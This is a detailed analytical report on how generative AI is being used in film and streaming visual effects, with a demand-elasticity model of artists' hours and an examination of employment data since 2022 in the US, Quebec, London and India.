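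The three productions Netflix named were all live action: *Glory* from India, *Brasil 70: A Saga do Tri* from Brazil and *The American Experiment* from the United States. They used generative tools for larger crowds, historical battles and establishing shots, which show where a scene takes place. In animation, Netflix has been hiring for a unit called INKubator. According to Lang, the job listings described it as a "GenAI-native" studio for shorts and specials. Netflix later called it an artist-led incubator and said its main animation studio would keep using traditional techniques.

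### Seventeen minutes of *The American Experiment*

Sarandos said that *The American Experiment*, a five-part documentary on US history, contains 17 minutes of AI-enhanced footage, made "twice as fast and at half the cost" (Gerut, *Netflix used AI to produce 17 minutes of a documentary*, 2026). At five seconds a shot, that would be about 200 shots.

This saving is much smaller than the one claimed for *The Eternaut*, although the models had improved in the meantime. The difference may come from what Netflix measured. *The Eternaut* example was a single scene made in an emergency, and an executive choosing an example for investors naturally picks a good one. An average over 17 minutes includes difficult shots as well as easy ones, so it is probably a better guide to what a production can expect.

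It is less clear whose work the saving came from. Lang compares the approach with other available methods, which for a historical documentary could mean visual effects or a day of filming with extras, costumes and horses. If the production would otherwise have staged its battles, the saving came mainly from the film crew and extras, and post-production artists may have gained work.

Sarandos also said that productions would often have left out such shots for lack of money or time, which is hard to reconcile with the saving of half the cost. Generating a shot that would otherwise have been cut added to the production's spending and took no paid work from anyone. If the production would have paid for the shot anyway, halving the cost probably did take work from someone. Netflix hasn't said how many of the 17 minutes fall into each group, so the displacement could be anywhere from none to about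 half the work.

On Netflix's July call with analysts, Sarandos forecast that the company's total spending on programmes would rise by about 10% in 2026, slightly above the average increase of the previous five years, according to AllMind's *Q2 2026 Netflix Inc Earnings Call* (2026). He expects Netflix to put most savings from AI into more programmes.

### The stadium crowds of *Brasil 70*

*Brasil 70* recreates the 1970 football World Cup. Its directors, Paulo and Pedro Morelli, wanted to tilt the camera up from the actor playing Pelé to show a packed stadium, but the production could not afford it. Eyeline filled the stands by combining filmed footage, traditional effects and generative tools. Girish Balakrishnan, who leads creative innovation at Netflix, said the shots would otherwise have been cut, according to Runway's *Netflix and FutureCel Still Let the Story Be the Why* (2026).

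If that is right, the generative tools created some conventional work, because the same shots needed traditional effects that nobody would otherwise have ordered. Balakrishnan was speaking at a festival run by Runway, which sells video models, and one of Runway's founders moderated the conversation. Neither company gains from an example in which a crowd specialist lost a contract. Still, it is plausible that a series would drop wide stadium shots when money was short, since a director can film a football match in close-up and use sound to suggest the crowd.

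He did not say how many people made the crowds, how many hours the work took, or how often the directors asked for changes. The number of changes matters for the cost because someone may have to generate and check a full stadium again after each round.

### InterPositive and routine clean-up

Netflix bought InterPositive, Ben Affleck's AI company, in March 2026 for a reported price of up to $600 million. That is about 3% of the $20 billion Netflix could spend on programmes this year, so a fairly small saving across the company could cover the purchase. Netflix's chief financial officer, Spence Neumann, said in April that the January forecast had already included costs for InterPositive and for the attempted purchase of Warner Bros. (MarketBeat, 2026).

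InterPositive trains its tools on a production's own footage to do routine jobs such as relighting a scene or removing a stunt performer's wires. These tools threaten existing work more directly than the stadium crowds do, because productions have to remove wires and already pay artists to do it, whereas a director can give up a wide shot of a stadium. If the tools remove wires faster, prep artists lose hours on films that would have been made anyway, unless the production orders enough extra work to fill them.

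Sarandos said in July that it was still "early days" for results from the acquisition, and he gave no figure for savings. In December he said that AI had made David Fincher's *The Further Misadventures of Cliff Booth* possible and not just cheaper, according to Bryant's *Ted Sarandos Says AI Made David Fincher's 'Cliff Booth' Possible* (2026). For employment, the claim that AI made the film possible matters more than the claim that it cut costs. If Netflix would not have made the film without AI, everyone who worked on it owes part of that job to the technology. If Netflix would have made it anyway at a higher cost, some of the extra money would have gone to artists and crew. As an executive, Sarandos has an obvious reason to prefer the first account.

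Netflix announced job losses in October, the week before its quarterly results, but they are poor evidence about visual effects because neither of the company's explanations involved generative models. Netflix said it would cut nearly 1,000 positions, about 6% of its workforce, as part of wider "organizational changes" (Ortutay and Chapman, *Netflix posts higher Q3 profit but revenue growth worries pull shares lower*, 2026). On its results call, it tied the shake-up to slowing viewing in the United States (Stout, *Netflix content shake-up and Q3 2026 results*, 2026).

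### *House of David*, from 73 shots to almost 400

The makers of Amazon's biblical series *House of David* have counted its AI shots, so the scale of its AI use is clearer than that of any of the Netflix productions. The first season used AI in 73 of its 850 visual-effects shots, or about 9%, according to *Amazon Prime Video uses AI to bring epic scenes to life*, a post on a class website at Canada's Allard School of Law. The entertainment site mxdwn reported that the artists began with ordinary software, including Unreal, Nuke and Photoshop, then developed the results with image and video generators such as Midjourney, Runway and Kling.

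One of those scenes shows the origin of the giant Goliath. The team first used Runway's tools for previs, then raised the resolution of the results enough to use them as finished images. In traditional previs, artists normally rebuild everything for the final shots, so planning material seldom appears on screen. *House of David Speeds Up VFX and Creates Photoreal Scenes*, a summary of a Runway customer story, says the scene took a couple of weeks instead of four to five months. It also says this saved about five months, which is more than the difference between those two times. As with *The Eternaut*, the longer time is an estimate for work that nobody did, and neither figure indicates how many people were involved.

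The number of AI-generated images in *House of David* rose to between 350 and 400 in its second season, according to TheWrap's *‘House of David’ Showrunner Defends Using 5x More AI in Season 2*. Without the season's total number of effects shots, it is unclear whether AI took a larger share or the series simply became more ambitious. Jon Erwin, who runs the series, said he lacked the budget to create some of its battles and places physically, and that the cost of the AI shots was "minuscule" compared with traditional effects.

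The second season also used an older video generator than one might expect. Vu Technologies (2025), which supplied the season's virtual production, identified it as Runway's Gen-3 Alpha, a low-resolution model from 2024. Effects artists in 2025 gave low resolution as one reason for keeping generated images out of finished work, but it evidently did not stop this popular streaming series from using hundreds of them.

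Jeff Thomas, who directed two of the episodes and specialises in generative AI, told the Miami Herald that each cost less than $5 million, while studios had expected the series to need $12–15 million an episode. Erwin would not disclose the budget. Even if Thomas is right, generated shots probably account for only part of the difference. The 400 shots across eight episodes average 50 an episode, so each shot would have had to save $140,000 to $200,000 to explain the whole difference. The production had also moved some filming from Greece to Los Angeles, where actors performed in front of a wall of LED screens showing the background, and the studio estimates may have been too high.

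Erwin argues that studios approve fewer projects mainly because of high costs and long schedules. He calls AI "an antidote to job loss" in remarks quoted by Chattaway, who writes a newsletter about biblical films. The first season offers some support for his view. If using AI for 73 shots made the series affordable, it helped fund the other 777 effects shots, which artists made without generative AI. But Amazon might have ordered a smaller version of the series anyway, and by the second season the team was using AI for several times as many shots.

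The first season reached 22 million viewers in 17 days, and Vu later put its total audience at more than 44 million. Viewers accepted a series with some generated effects, but fewer than one in ten of its effects shots used AI, so we can't tell from these figures whether they would accept a series made mostly with AI.

### When models generate the picture itself

The director Darren Aronofsky has gone further with a historical docudrama series in which models generate the video. *Why Darren Aronofsky thought an AI-generated historical docudrama was a good idea* cites an unnamed member of the production, who said that people drew the storyboards, found references for the characters and places, and decided how each shot should look. Human actors recorded the dialogue, and people also did the music, editing, visual effects and colour correction.

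Even a series made of generated video needed visual-effects artists. A conventional historical drama needs them too, along with a large film crew, and without headcounts for both the series and a comparable drama, there is no way to tell how much effects work was left. The member of the production also had good reason to stress the human contribution, since an AI-generated series from a well-known director was bound to attract criticism.

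Other productions fall between these extremes. Two of them, Erwin's *The Old Stories: Moses* and Doug Liman's Bitcoin thriller, put real actors in generated surroundings. Liman's film would be a better test of the effect on labour than a short film made by one person, because a production of that size would normally hire vendors, whose bids could be compared with the film's 1,650 planned person-weeks.

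### From planning into final pixels

Three productions released in 2025 had AI-generated material on screen, and by mid-2026 Netflix was using generative AI mainly in post-production rather than planning. In early 2025, artists had told researchers in Auckland and Melbourne that generative AI rarely produced final images, but that can no longer be assumed of streaming television.

Most examples of generated final pixels are crowds, battles, collapsing buildings and distant places, where a small error in one figure or window is easy to miss. Actors still give most lead performances, and even the younger faces in *Happy Gilmore 2* relied on captured performances. This fits the estimate by Eyeline's Mohsen Mousavi that models can do 60–70% of the work, with artists needed for the rest. The productions with published shot counts or savings are series and documentaries with limited budgets, so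 they are weak evidence about effects-heavy cinema films, whose directors can pay for many more rounds of changes.

Estimating how many jobs any of these savings represents requires knowing how many hours artists spent on the finished shots, including rejected versions and repairs, and how many hours the same shots would have taken without a model. Vendors' old bids give a reasonable idea of the second number for rig removal and other routine work, but no vendor had a reason to estimate it for a stadium crowd that the directors would otherwise have cut.

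## Whether cheaper shots mean fewer artists

If a generative model halves the time a shot takes, studios would have to order twice as many shots to keep the same artists busy. Whether they do depends on how far the price of a shot falls and how strongly they respond to the lower price.

### From 40 hours a shot to 20

Suppose a vendor makes 1,000 shots a year at 40 hours each, which is 40,000 hours of work, and new software cuts the time to 20 hours. The number of shots that studios then buy is:

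*new shots = 1,000 × (old price ÷ new price)^e*

Here *e* is the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one percent. The formula assumes that *e* is the same at every price.

If the labour per shot fell from 40 hours to 20 and the price consisted entirely of labour, the price would halve too. At a price elasticity of demand of 0.5, studios that had bought 1,000 shots would then buy 1,000 × 2^0.5, or 1,414. Those would take about 28,300 hours, 29% fewer than before. At an elasticity of 1, total hours would stay the same, and at 1.5 they would rise by 41%.

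But a vendor's price also covers computers, software, offices and debt. Suppose artists cost $60 an hour and labour is 60% of the price. A 40-hour shot then contains $2,400 of labour and $1,600 of other costs, and sells for $4,000. Halving the hours saves $1,200, so the price falls to $2,800, a cut of only 30%. To keep the artists fully employed, studios must still buy 2,000 shots:

*(4,000 ÷ 2,800)^e = 2, so e = log 2 ÷ log 1.43 ≈ 1.9*

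| Elasticity | Total hours if the price halves | Total hours if the price falls 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 28,300 (−29%) | 23,900 (−40%) |
| 1 | 40,000 (no change) | 28,600 (−29%) |
| 1.5 | 56,600 (+41%) | 34,100 (−15%) |
| 2 | 80,000 (+100%) | 40,800 (+2%) |

At the break-even point, studios pay $5.6 million for 2,000 shots, where they used to pay $4 million for 1,000. Employment therefore holds only if cheaper effects lead studios to spend 40% more on effects in total. Bigger savings make employment harder to maintain. If software removed 90% of the hours, the price would fall by 54%, and studios would need to buy ten times as many shots, which would require an elasticity of about 3.

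The 60% figure is realistic for a large vendor. Prime Focus (2026), the parent company of DNEG, spent 53% of its revenue on employees in the year to March 2026, or about 60% if technicians' fees and technical services count as labour. Interest and depreciation took another 25%, and those costs don't shrink when artists work fewer hours. UK Screen Alliance's *The economic value of the UK's VFX sector* reports that British effects companies' employment costs were £517.6 million in 2019, equal to 73% of the £710 million total spending on effects. The break-even elasticity is well above 1 across this range, falling from about 2.2 at a labour share of 53% to 1.5 at 73%.

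### Cotton, steel and superhero films

Measuring the elasticity of demand for visual effects would require prices and quantities for comparable shots over several years. Vendors' bids are confidential, and the public figures on costs, shot counts and credits are not enough to calculate it, so the available evidence is indirect.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, Bessen (2019) roughly estimated the elasticity of demand in three American industries. It fell from 2.13 in 1810 to 0.02 in 1995 for cotton cloth, from 3.49 in 1860 to 0.16 in 1982 for steel, and from 6.77 in 1910 to 0.15 in 2007 for cars. Bessen's explanation is that people value some uses of a product more than others. While the price is high, they can't afford most of those uses, and each price cut brings many within reach. Once people have most of what they want, further cuts add little demand.

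Employment followed the same path. During the nineteenth century, output per worker in cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold, but Americans bought a hundred times as much cloth, so the mills needed more workers. Later gains in productivity mostly removed jobs. Cheaper shots could likewise create visual-effects work for some years and then destroy it. Bessen's own break-even point is an elasticity of 1, because his model assumes that the price falls in proportion to the labour required.

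The most expensive films may have little room left to add effects shots. *The Matrix* (1999) had 420, according to a producer whose remarks dark_b reposted in *As the demand for visual effects grows a shortage of artists looms*. VFX Voice reported that *Iron Man* had about 1,000 and *Avengers: Endgame* had 2,496. *Endgame* had about 2,700 shots altogether (Computer Graphics World's *'Avengers: Endgame' A VFX Wonder*), so only about 200 had no effects. A similar film could still make each shot more elaborate.

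Most productions have more room to add effects. In 2019, effects accounted for 15.3% of spending on films that claimed British tax relief and 2.5% of spending on high-end television. Some of those productions probably also bought effects outside Britain, so the true shares may be higher.

Film credits are the best evidence for the optimistic view that cheaper shots won't mean fewer artists. In *Which film jobs are increasing and which are decreasing?*, Follows studied 7,905 films released in North American cinemas from 2000 to 2018. The average film in 2018 credited four times as many visual-effects workers as in 2000, and the number of films released each year had also grown. Computers and software improved enormously over the same period, evidently without preventing a long rise in employment. Follows found that most of the effects were wholly new rather than replacements for physical ones.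 But credits for optical effects and for handling film negatives declined sharply, so the new jobs often went to different people from those who had lost work.

The credits don't show how much of this growth came from lower prices. Franchises and streaming services also increased demand, and studios often limit how many names a vendor can list. Market figures suggest new buyers mattered a lot. Technicolor Creative Studios' *Universal Registration Document 2022* (2023), using FTI Consulting estimates, put worldwide spending on film effects at $2.5 billion in both 2018 and 2022, while spending on effects for streaming and premium cable series rose from $0.5 billion to $1.7 billion. Streaming companies were competing for subscribers in those years and would probably have ordered many of these series even if effects had not become cheaper.

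An elasticity near 2 therefore seems plausible for low-budget films and television, which can afford few effects today, but much less plausible for blockbusters. However, the buyers most likely to respond to a lower price are also the most likely to do the work themselves instead of hiring vendors. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) explains that cheaper production raises demand for workers only if technology cannot easily replace them in producing the extra output.

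*Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulates a general labour market in which AI workers compete with people for new positions as well as old ones. At an elasticity of 1.5, unemployment rose by 7.2 percentage points, whereas the simple calculation with a halved price gives a gain in jobs. Displacement nearly vanished only at elasticities of 4 and above. At 1.5, reduced hiring accounted for more of the lost jobs than layoffs did. Losses would also appear as reduced hiring in a trade where artists work from contract to contract.

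### Putting the savings into more programmes

Netflix's Ted Sarandos said in July that savings from AI "will likely be reinvested into more content" (Gerut). This reinvestment would help artists less than it seems to.

In the example, halving the hours saves the studio $1.2 million on 1,000 shots. If the studio spends all of that on more effects, its $4 million budget now buys 1,429 shots, which take 28,600 hours of work. Artists still lose 29% of their hours, because labour is now only 43% of the price of each shot.

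A studio that puts the money into new films will spend most of it on actors, crews, sets and other things besides effects. At the British share of 15.3%, about $184,000 of the $1.2 million would go to effects. That pays for 66 extra shots, so total hours fall by 47%. If the money goes into television at the 2.5% share, hours fall by 49%, almost as much as with no reinvestment. Cheaper effects may persuade producers to spend a larger share of the budget on them, but that share would have to grow a great deal to offset the lost hours.

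Some of Netflix's new spending will go to programmes that need hardly any effects. Gerut reports that live programming, which should make up 5% of this year's total, is contributing to the increase. Netflix also spent $4.7 billion buying back its own shares in the second quarter of 2026, so savings could also go to shareholders.

### Shots that would otherwise have been dropped

The other common reply is that many generated shots would never have been made without AI. Girish Balakrishnan of Netflix made this point about the stadium crowds in *Brasil 70*, and suggested asking which scenes other films could now keep instead of leaving them "on the cutting room floor" (Runway).

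Adding shots that a production could not previously afford displaces no one, but this reply leaves out the hours lost on existing shots. If our production restores 300 shots at 20 hours each, they add 6,000 hours of work. The original 1,000 shots now take 20,000 hours instead of 40,000, so the total is 26,000 hours, down 35%. The production would have to restore 1,000 shots to make up the whole loss.

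The elasticity already includes restored shots, since they are extra purchases at a lower price. Adding them separately to an estimate based on a high elasticity counts them twice.

### Who keeps the money

On a job already under a fixed bid, the vendor keeps the $1.2 million saving, so the studio has no reason to order more shots. Artists can therefore lose hours immediately, while any growth in demand has to wait for later bids and films. Employment could still recover fully after early job losses, but some artists who need the income may have left the trade by then.

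Competition should push vendors to pass the saving on to studios in later bids. Something similar is already happening in advertising, where clients' purchasing departments increasingly expect agencies to pass on AI savings as lower fees, according to Digiday's *As AI alters cost of creative, indie agencies review how they charge*. In visual effects, Roland Berger expects the worst pressure on mid-sized vendors, which have relied on income from roto, clean-up and compositing. Faster work lets the most prestigious vendors lower their prices and the cheapest ones take on more work, so mid-sized vendors lose business to both.

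Studios can also use the savings to ask for more changes. Govaere warns that clients may use faster tools to justify demanding extra work at shorter notice and for less money. Jake Maymudes, head of the vendor Wylie Co., told VFX Voice that a vendor often has to absorb the cost when a client decides a shot is too blue or too dark. Earlier tools have had a similar effect. Neil Roche of Milk VFX said that using the Unreal game engine for finished shots allows more iterations as well as faster rendering (VFX Voice).

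If cheap changes lead a director to ask for more versions, a shot that could take 20 hours instead of 40 might take 30. Half of the lost work comes back, but a vendor that bid a fixed price may not be paid for it. Unpaid work can keep artists busy for a while and still bankrupt their employer, and having plenty of orders offers little protection. Technicolor Creative Studios, the owner of MPC, increased its revenue by 30% in 2022, but its adjusted profit before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation fell from 13% of revenue to 3%, and the company collapsed in 2025.

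A studio that owns its vendor, as Netflix owns Eyeline, can order more shots without waiting for rival vendors to cut their prices.

### Sixty-four attempts for one shot

So far the example has treated the software as free. Artists throw most clips away, so each clip they keep costs more than the list price of a single clip.

Higgsfield used its AI video platform to make the 95-minute fantasy film *Hell Grind*. The company told Screen International that the first 25 minutes took 16,181 generations for 253 finished shots, or 64 attempts per shot. The film cost about $500,000, including $400,000 for computing (Creative Bloq's *The future is one person making a whole film*). If shots in the rest of the film were of similar length, it had about 960 in total, and computing cost around $415 per finished shot. A five-second clip from Seedance 2.0 had a list price of 76 cents in August.

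The $415 figure is rough because Higgsfield wants to advertise its platform and the computing bill may reflect its own prices. Less demanding projects need far fewer attempts. *AI Filmmaking*, a guide from invideo, which also sells AI video tools, describes a three-minute animation that cost about $950 and used 41 of 164 generated clips, or four attempts and about $23 for each clip used.

The full cost of a generated shot has two parts:

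*full cost = attempts × price per attempt + hours of preparing, checking and repairing × hourly wage*

Generating 64 attempts at 76 cents each adds only $49 to the example, which raises the cost of the shot from $2,800 to $2,849 and the break-even elasticity from 1.9 to 2.0. With $415 of computing, the shot costs $3,215, a price cut of just 20%, and the break-even elasticity is 3.2. Expensive computing slows displacement by giving vendors less reason to use the models, but if they use them anyway, the smaller price cut does less to attract new orders.

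For a vendor, labor usually matters more than computing. Watching 64 clips for 30 seconds each takes 32 minutes, which costs $32 at $60 an hour. Spending two days repairing the chosen clip costs $960, more than twice the *Hell Grind* computing bill. Higgsfield's team was also choosing shots for its own film, while a vendor has to satisfy a client, and each new note can start another round of generating and checking.

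Computing could become more expensive if today's prices are below cost. Activant Capital's *Is Video AI Having Its GPT-3 Moment?* (2026) calls the video market "economically punishing" for the companies in it. If the computing bill for a *Hell Grind* shot tripled to $1,245, it would cancel the $1,200 saved on labour. Competition from downloadable models makes such a rise unlikely.

### When a tax credit pays part of the wages

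Tax credits can change whether an artist or a model is cheaper. Suppose a region refunds 25% of artists' wages but nothing on computing. A rotoscoping job with $1,000 in wages then costs the production $750. A model that does the same job for $800 would be cheaper than the artist without the credit but more expensive with it, so the production has a reason to keep the artist. A government weakens that incentive if it cuts the credit, as Quebec did in 2024.

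Such a credit also reduces the studio's savings from automation, because it refunds only wages that are actually paid. In the example, the credit lowers the original price of a shot from $4,000 to $3,400. Halving the hours then lowers it to $2,500, a 26% cut, so demand grows less than it would without the credit. The break-even elasticity rises from 1.9 to about 2.3. A wage credit therefore makes a vendor less likely to replace artists, but it also means fewer new orders if the vendor does replace them.

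The British tax credit refunds 29.25%, after tax, of what productions spend on effects work in the UK. UK Screen Alliance says this includes the cost of using AI to create or alter images, so productions get the same rate whether they spend the money on artists or on software.

Productions cannot claim the British credit for work outsourced abroad, but they can claim it for cloud rendering wherever the servers are, provided that artists in the UK control it. If a London vendor charges £100 for AI-assisted roto, the production pays £70.75 after the credit, so a roto team in India has to charge less than £70.75 to keep the job.

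## Visual-effects employment since 2022 and what explains it

Visual-effects artists have lost a lot of paid work since 2022, especially in the United States and Quebec. Most of the US film industry's job losses came before studios began putting generated video into finished shots, so most of those losses must have other causes. AI is more likely to have reduced rotoscoping work, junior hiring and concept art, but the data on all three are poor.

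### What the US counts include

The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 57,100 jobs for special effects artists and animators in 2024 and 51,900 in 2025, a fall of 9%. The occupation includes people who make games, cartoons and advertisements as well as film effects. Employers report their own staff in a survey, but the bureau estimates the number of self-employed people from a household survey, using a conversion table to divide the answers among occupations. Self-employed people made up 62% of the count in 2024 and 63% in 2025, so part of the fall could come from the estimation method.

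The employee figures are firmer, and they separate film from games to some extent.

| Employees in the occupation | May 2022 | May 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All industries | 35,990 | 29,940 | about 21,700 |
| Film and video companies | 16,700 | 12,280 | about 6,900 |
| Software publishers, including many game companies | 4,990 | 4,360 | about 4,600 |

The first two columns come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2022* and *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2023*. The third is approximate because it multiplies the annual count's total of 57,100 by the count's rounded percentages. The same calculation gives about 19,200 employees in 2025.

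The fall between 2022 and 2023 is only about 1.6 times its standard error (the typical size of a sampling error), so it could be due to chance. The fall by 2024 is too large to be explained that way. The decline was mostly in film and video companies, which lost almost 60% of their effects artists and animators in two years, while the number at software publishers barely changed.

The Los Angeles area had 14,410 staff special-effects artists and animators in May 2022 and 10,340 a year later. WageDex's *Special Effects Artists and Animators in Los Angeles-Long Beach-Anaheim*, a page on a salary site that republishes Bureau of Labor Statistics data, gives 4,650 for May 2025. If that copy is accurate, the area lost about two-thirds of these jobs in three years.

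### When the film jobs disappeared

Annual figures are too coarse to show whether losses came before or after a particular event. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Picture this* (2026) gives monthly figures for all employees of US film and video production companies. US industry statistics put specialist effects vendors in a separate category, post-production, so the monthly series mainly covers the companies that buy effects.

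| Month | Production jobs | Share of the eventual loss | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | 289,100 | 0% | Peak |
| April 2023 | 251,800 | 36% | Last month before the writers' strike |
| October 2023 | 204,100 | 82% | Actors on strike |
| February 2024 | 232,800 | 54% | Strikes over |
| November 2024 | 196,800 | 89% | Streaming companies cutting costs |
| April 2025 | 194,200 | 91% | Netflix releases *The Eternaut* |
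| February 2026 | 185,200 | 100% | Preliminary figure |

The strikes explain the deep fall in 2023 and the partial recovery afterwards, but not the whole decline. More than a third of the loss came before the writers' strike began, and production companies shed another 36,000 jobs between February and November 2024, after both strikes had ended. Spending cuts fit the losses in those two periods better. Streaming companies ordered many series during the pandemic, then cut costs and shelved shows, according to Seale's (2026) report from Canada, *VFX artists sound the alarm*.

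*The Eternaut* was the first Netflix global title to use generative AI, according to TheWrap. By the month of its release, 91% of the fall in production jobs had already happened. The industry lost another 9,000 jobs over the next ten months, but monthly employment is too erratic to conclude much from that loss. Employment rose by 13,500 in January 2026 and fell by 15,000 in February.

The dates rule out AI as the cause of most of the fall of over 35% in production jobs reported in *AI & the Film Industry* (Hannan, 2026). Readers could easily conclude otherwise, because the figure comes straight after a description of how the film crews' union wants to limit AI. AI could still have had a smaller effect. Vendors were using machine learning for rotoscoping before 2022, image models could already produce concept art by then, and a studio may cut budgets because it expects software to become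 cheaper.

Production jobs fell 23%, from an average of about 280,000 in 2022 to 217,000 in 2024. The number of effects artists employed by film companies fell much further, by almost 60%. Moving work abroad is a likely cause of the difference, since effects work can move without the actors or the set. Sony Pictures Imageworks moved most of its operations from the Los Angeles area to Vancouver in 2014, when film companies in British Columbia could recover about 60% of their local labour costs (Westside Today (2014)). Some vendors may also have replaced employees with freelancers, who don't appear in the employer survey. Generative video is unlikely to explain the gap, which had opened by 2024.

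The gap seems to have stopped growing in 2025. The number of effects artists and animators fell by 9% that year, while average production employment fell by 11%. If generated shots had caused large extra job losses among artists in the first year those shots appeared on screen, the number of artists should have fallen faster than production employment. The comparison is rough because the artist figure includes people who work in games, but it shows no sign of an early AI shock in the United States.

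### Quebec's 20 months

Quebec lost an estimated 4,167 animation and VFX jobs between January 2023 and late summer 2024, more than half of the roughly 8,000 it had in late 2022. Cartoon Brew's *Quebec’s Animation And VFX Industries Are Collapsing* cites the Quebec Film and Television Council, which promotes the province as a place to make films, for the estimate.

The losses began with the Hollywood strikes, which cut off the supply of footage. In spring 2024 the province also changed its tax credit. It raised the basic rate from 20% to 25%, but capped the eligible part of an effects contract at 65%. On a contract of C$10 million that had previously qualified in full, the basic credit fell from C$2 million to C$1.625 million:

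*before: 20% × 10 million = 2 million*

*after: 25% × 65% × 10 million = 1.625 million*

A client could avoid the difference by sending the work elsewhere. At least four studios were closing by August 2024, and four more were looking to leave the province. Seale reports that British Columbia raised its own credit to as much as 40% in early 2025, which gave productions another reason to move there.

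The council and the film crews' union both wanted the cap removed, so they had reason to stress it. The cap came more than a year into the decline, and the total for all 20 months doesn't show how many jobs had already been lost by then. Framestore, a large vendor, closed its studio in Vancouver, where Quebec's rules did not apply, in mid-2024, citing an industry-wide drop in production. A shortage of work therefore seems to have started the losses, and the tax change probably deepened them in Quebec.

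Generative video could have caused very little of the job loss, because the best-known model, Sora, was either unannounced or open only to selected users for most of that period. AI could have a larger effect on the recovery. If orders return to Montreal and vendors use AI to fill them with fewer artists, some of the jobs lost to the strikes and the tax cap won't come back.

### Technicolor, London and the world head counts

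Technicolor's collapse in February 2025 closed two well-known effects companies, MPC and The Mill, and Jellyfish Pictures followed in March. The closures eliminated about 500 jobs in the UK, according to IBC, a broadcasting trade show that also publishes industry news. Technicolor's effects business was already in trouble in 2022, when its profits collapsed despite growing revenue, and it had to restructure its debts in 2023. No video model could deliver a usable film shot when those problems began, so debt and unprofitable contracts are much better explanations than AI.

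The 2025 edition of Joseph Bell's *Visual Effects and Animation World Atlas* lists 12,354 people in Los Angeles, 10,866 in Mumbai and 10,564 in London. London's total had fallen by 5.1% in a year, or about 570 people, so the closures could explain nearly all of that decline.

The worldwide workforce grew by 9.3% in the second half of 2024 and shrank by 7.6% in the first half of 2025, for a net gain of 1%. A stable world total alongside falling American employment is consistent with work moving to other countries. TVBEurope's *The VFX and Animation World Atlas reveals global industry growth* reports that some productions delayed projects while waiting for better British tax incentives. Part of the fall in London may therefore have been temporary.

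The Atlas draws on company websites and people's social media profiles (Animation Magazine's *VFX & Animation World Atlas 2025 Edition Reveals Global Industry Growth* (2025)). This is a reasonable way to find freelancers and staff in dozens of countries, but artists who lose their jobs may not update their profiles for months. The Atlas lists more than 12,000 people in Los Angeles, while the employer survey has fewer than 5,000 because it leaves out freelancers. The Atlas editions can't be combined into a longer series because their coverage differs. *Visual Effects World Atlas 2024* (Bell, 2024) covered about 55,000 people at 560 effects companies and left out animation, whereas the 2025 edition covers 120,000 people at 2,450 studios.

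London may soon provide a better test of AI's effect. In mid-2025, 71% of the companies that UK Screen Alliance surveyed had received more sales enquiries since the tax credit improved, and its chief executive, Neil Hatton, expected growth of more than 5% in the following year. The Alliance represents these companies and had campaigned for them, so the forecast may be too optimistic. If British vendors have since delivered many more shots with the same number of artists, the strikes can't explain why employment didn't grow.

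### Why Sony closed Pixomondo

Sony bought the visual-effects company Pixomondo in 2022 and announced in 2026 that it would wind it down. Pixomondo ran seven studios in the United States, Canada, the UK and Germany. Creamer reports in *Sony Pictures to wind down Pixomondo* that Sony wanted to concentrate its effects work at Imageworks, which it also owns. Pixomondo's management said 500 people were affected (AWN).

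Cartoon Brew's *Sony Shutters Oscar-Winning VFX Studio Pixomondo, Just Four Years After Acquiring It* describes the closure as part of a move by major studios to bring effects work in-house. An owner with two vendors can save money by closing one, without any change in software, because it no longer pays for two sets of offices and managers. Pixomondo closed after AI-generated shots had reached the screen, however, so timing alone doesn't rule out AI as a factor. The number of artists that Imageworks, Sony's other effects company, hires to take on Pixomondo's share of the work would be better evidence of AI's effect on jobs than the closure itself.

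### Roto work in India

If software is replacing effects artists, rotoscoping artists should be among the first to lose their jobs, but few of them work in the countries with the best employment statistics. Bell told the news site Rest of World in April 2026 that more than 90% of Hollywood's rotoscoping is done in India (the article also ran in The Express Tribune as *Between a bot and a hard place*). If software eliminated all of those jobs in India, the US count of effects artists would hardly change. It might even rise if American vendors stopped sending that work abroad.

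Bell said AI "hasn't swept away those jobs yet", but he expected it to do so soon. He also warned that it may create fewer jobs than it replaces. He compiles the Atlas, so he follows the industry's workforce more closely than most people, and he doesn't sell effects or software in that role.

His account differs in emphasis from that of Balakrishnan R, head of the Indian vendor Basilic Fly Studio, who had said three months earlier that AI was already doing much of the roto and clean-up. Both could be right. Vendors may still need artists to correct the software's outlines, or they may have used the time saved to take on more shots. Low wages in India could also slow the change, because a tool that saves 100 hours of an artist's time saves less money in Chennai than in London, and so takes longer to pay for itself.

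Counting Indian roto artists every few months would largely settle whether these jobs are disappearing. The Atlas figure for Mumbai covers all effects and animation jobs, so growth in other departments could hide a fall in roto jobs.

### Junior artists and the queue for jobs

Automated rotoscoping also threatens entry-level jobs in places such as London and Toronto. Seale writes that, according to the consultancy Roland Berger, vendors increasingly use AI tools for tasks that once took large teams of juniors months.

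Vendors would probably have hired fewer juniors after 2022 even without generative tools. The strikes and closures left thousands of experienced artists looking for work, and a company with one vacancy can choose someone with ten years' experience. Canadian government data show more graphic arts and visual production workers in the Toronto region than jobs for them. A fall in junior hiring is therefore weak evidence of automation while experienced artists are also unemployed. It would be stronger evidence if they had found work again and vendors still hired few juniors.

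Cuts in junior hiring are also hard to count because, unlike a layoff, a vacancy that a vendor never advertises usually leaves no record. The two junior artists whom Narayan and colleagues interviewed in 2025 were still tracing by hand, but such interviews leave out the juniors whom vendors decided not to hire.

AI has also created some temporary work for effects artists. In late 2025, recruiters offered Canadian artists short contracts at Meta. A similar advertisement described the work as reviewing image collections, judging generated pictures and helping adjust a model's output. Sam Cole, an artist in Toronto who didn't reply to the recruiters, told Seale, "They're recruiting us to put ourselves out of business." An artist who worked on the project thought it was closer to advanced social media filters than to film effects. The number of contracts isn't public. Three months of such work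 may help an artist through a gap between films, but it doesn't replace the first job where a junior learns the trade.

### Concept art and the 2026 survey of visual artists

Concept artists were exposed to generative models earlier than compositors. A director only needs to look at a concept picture and decide whether the costume or building is right, so the picture doesn't have to match a camera move or open correctly in Nuke. Image models could produce such pictures several years before video models could produce a finished shot. Netflix's *Billionaires' Bunker* used generative tools for concept pictures of costumes and sets. Concept artists could therefore have begun losing jobs while film jobs were falling for other reasons, but the official count doesn't list concept artists separately.

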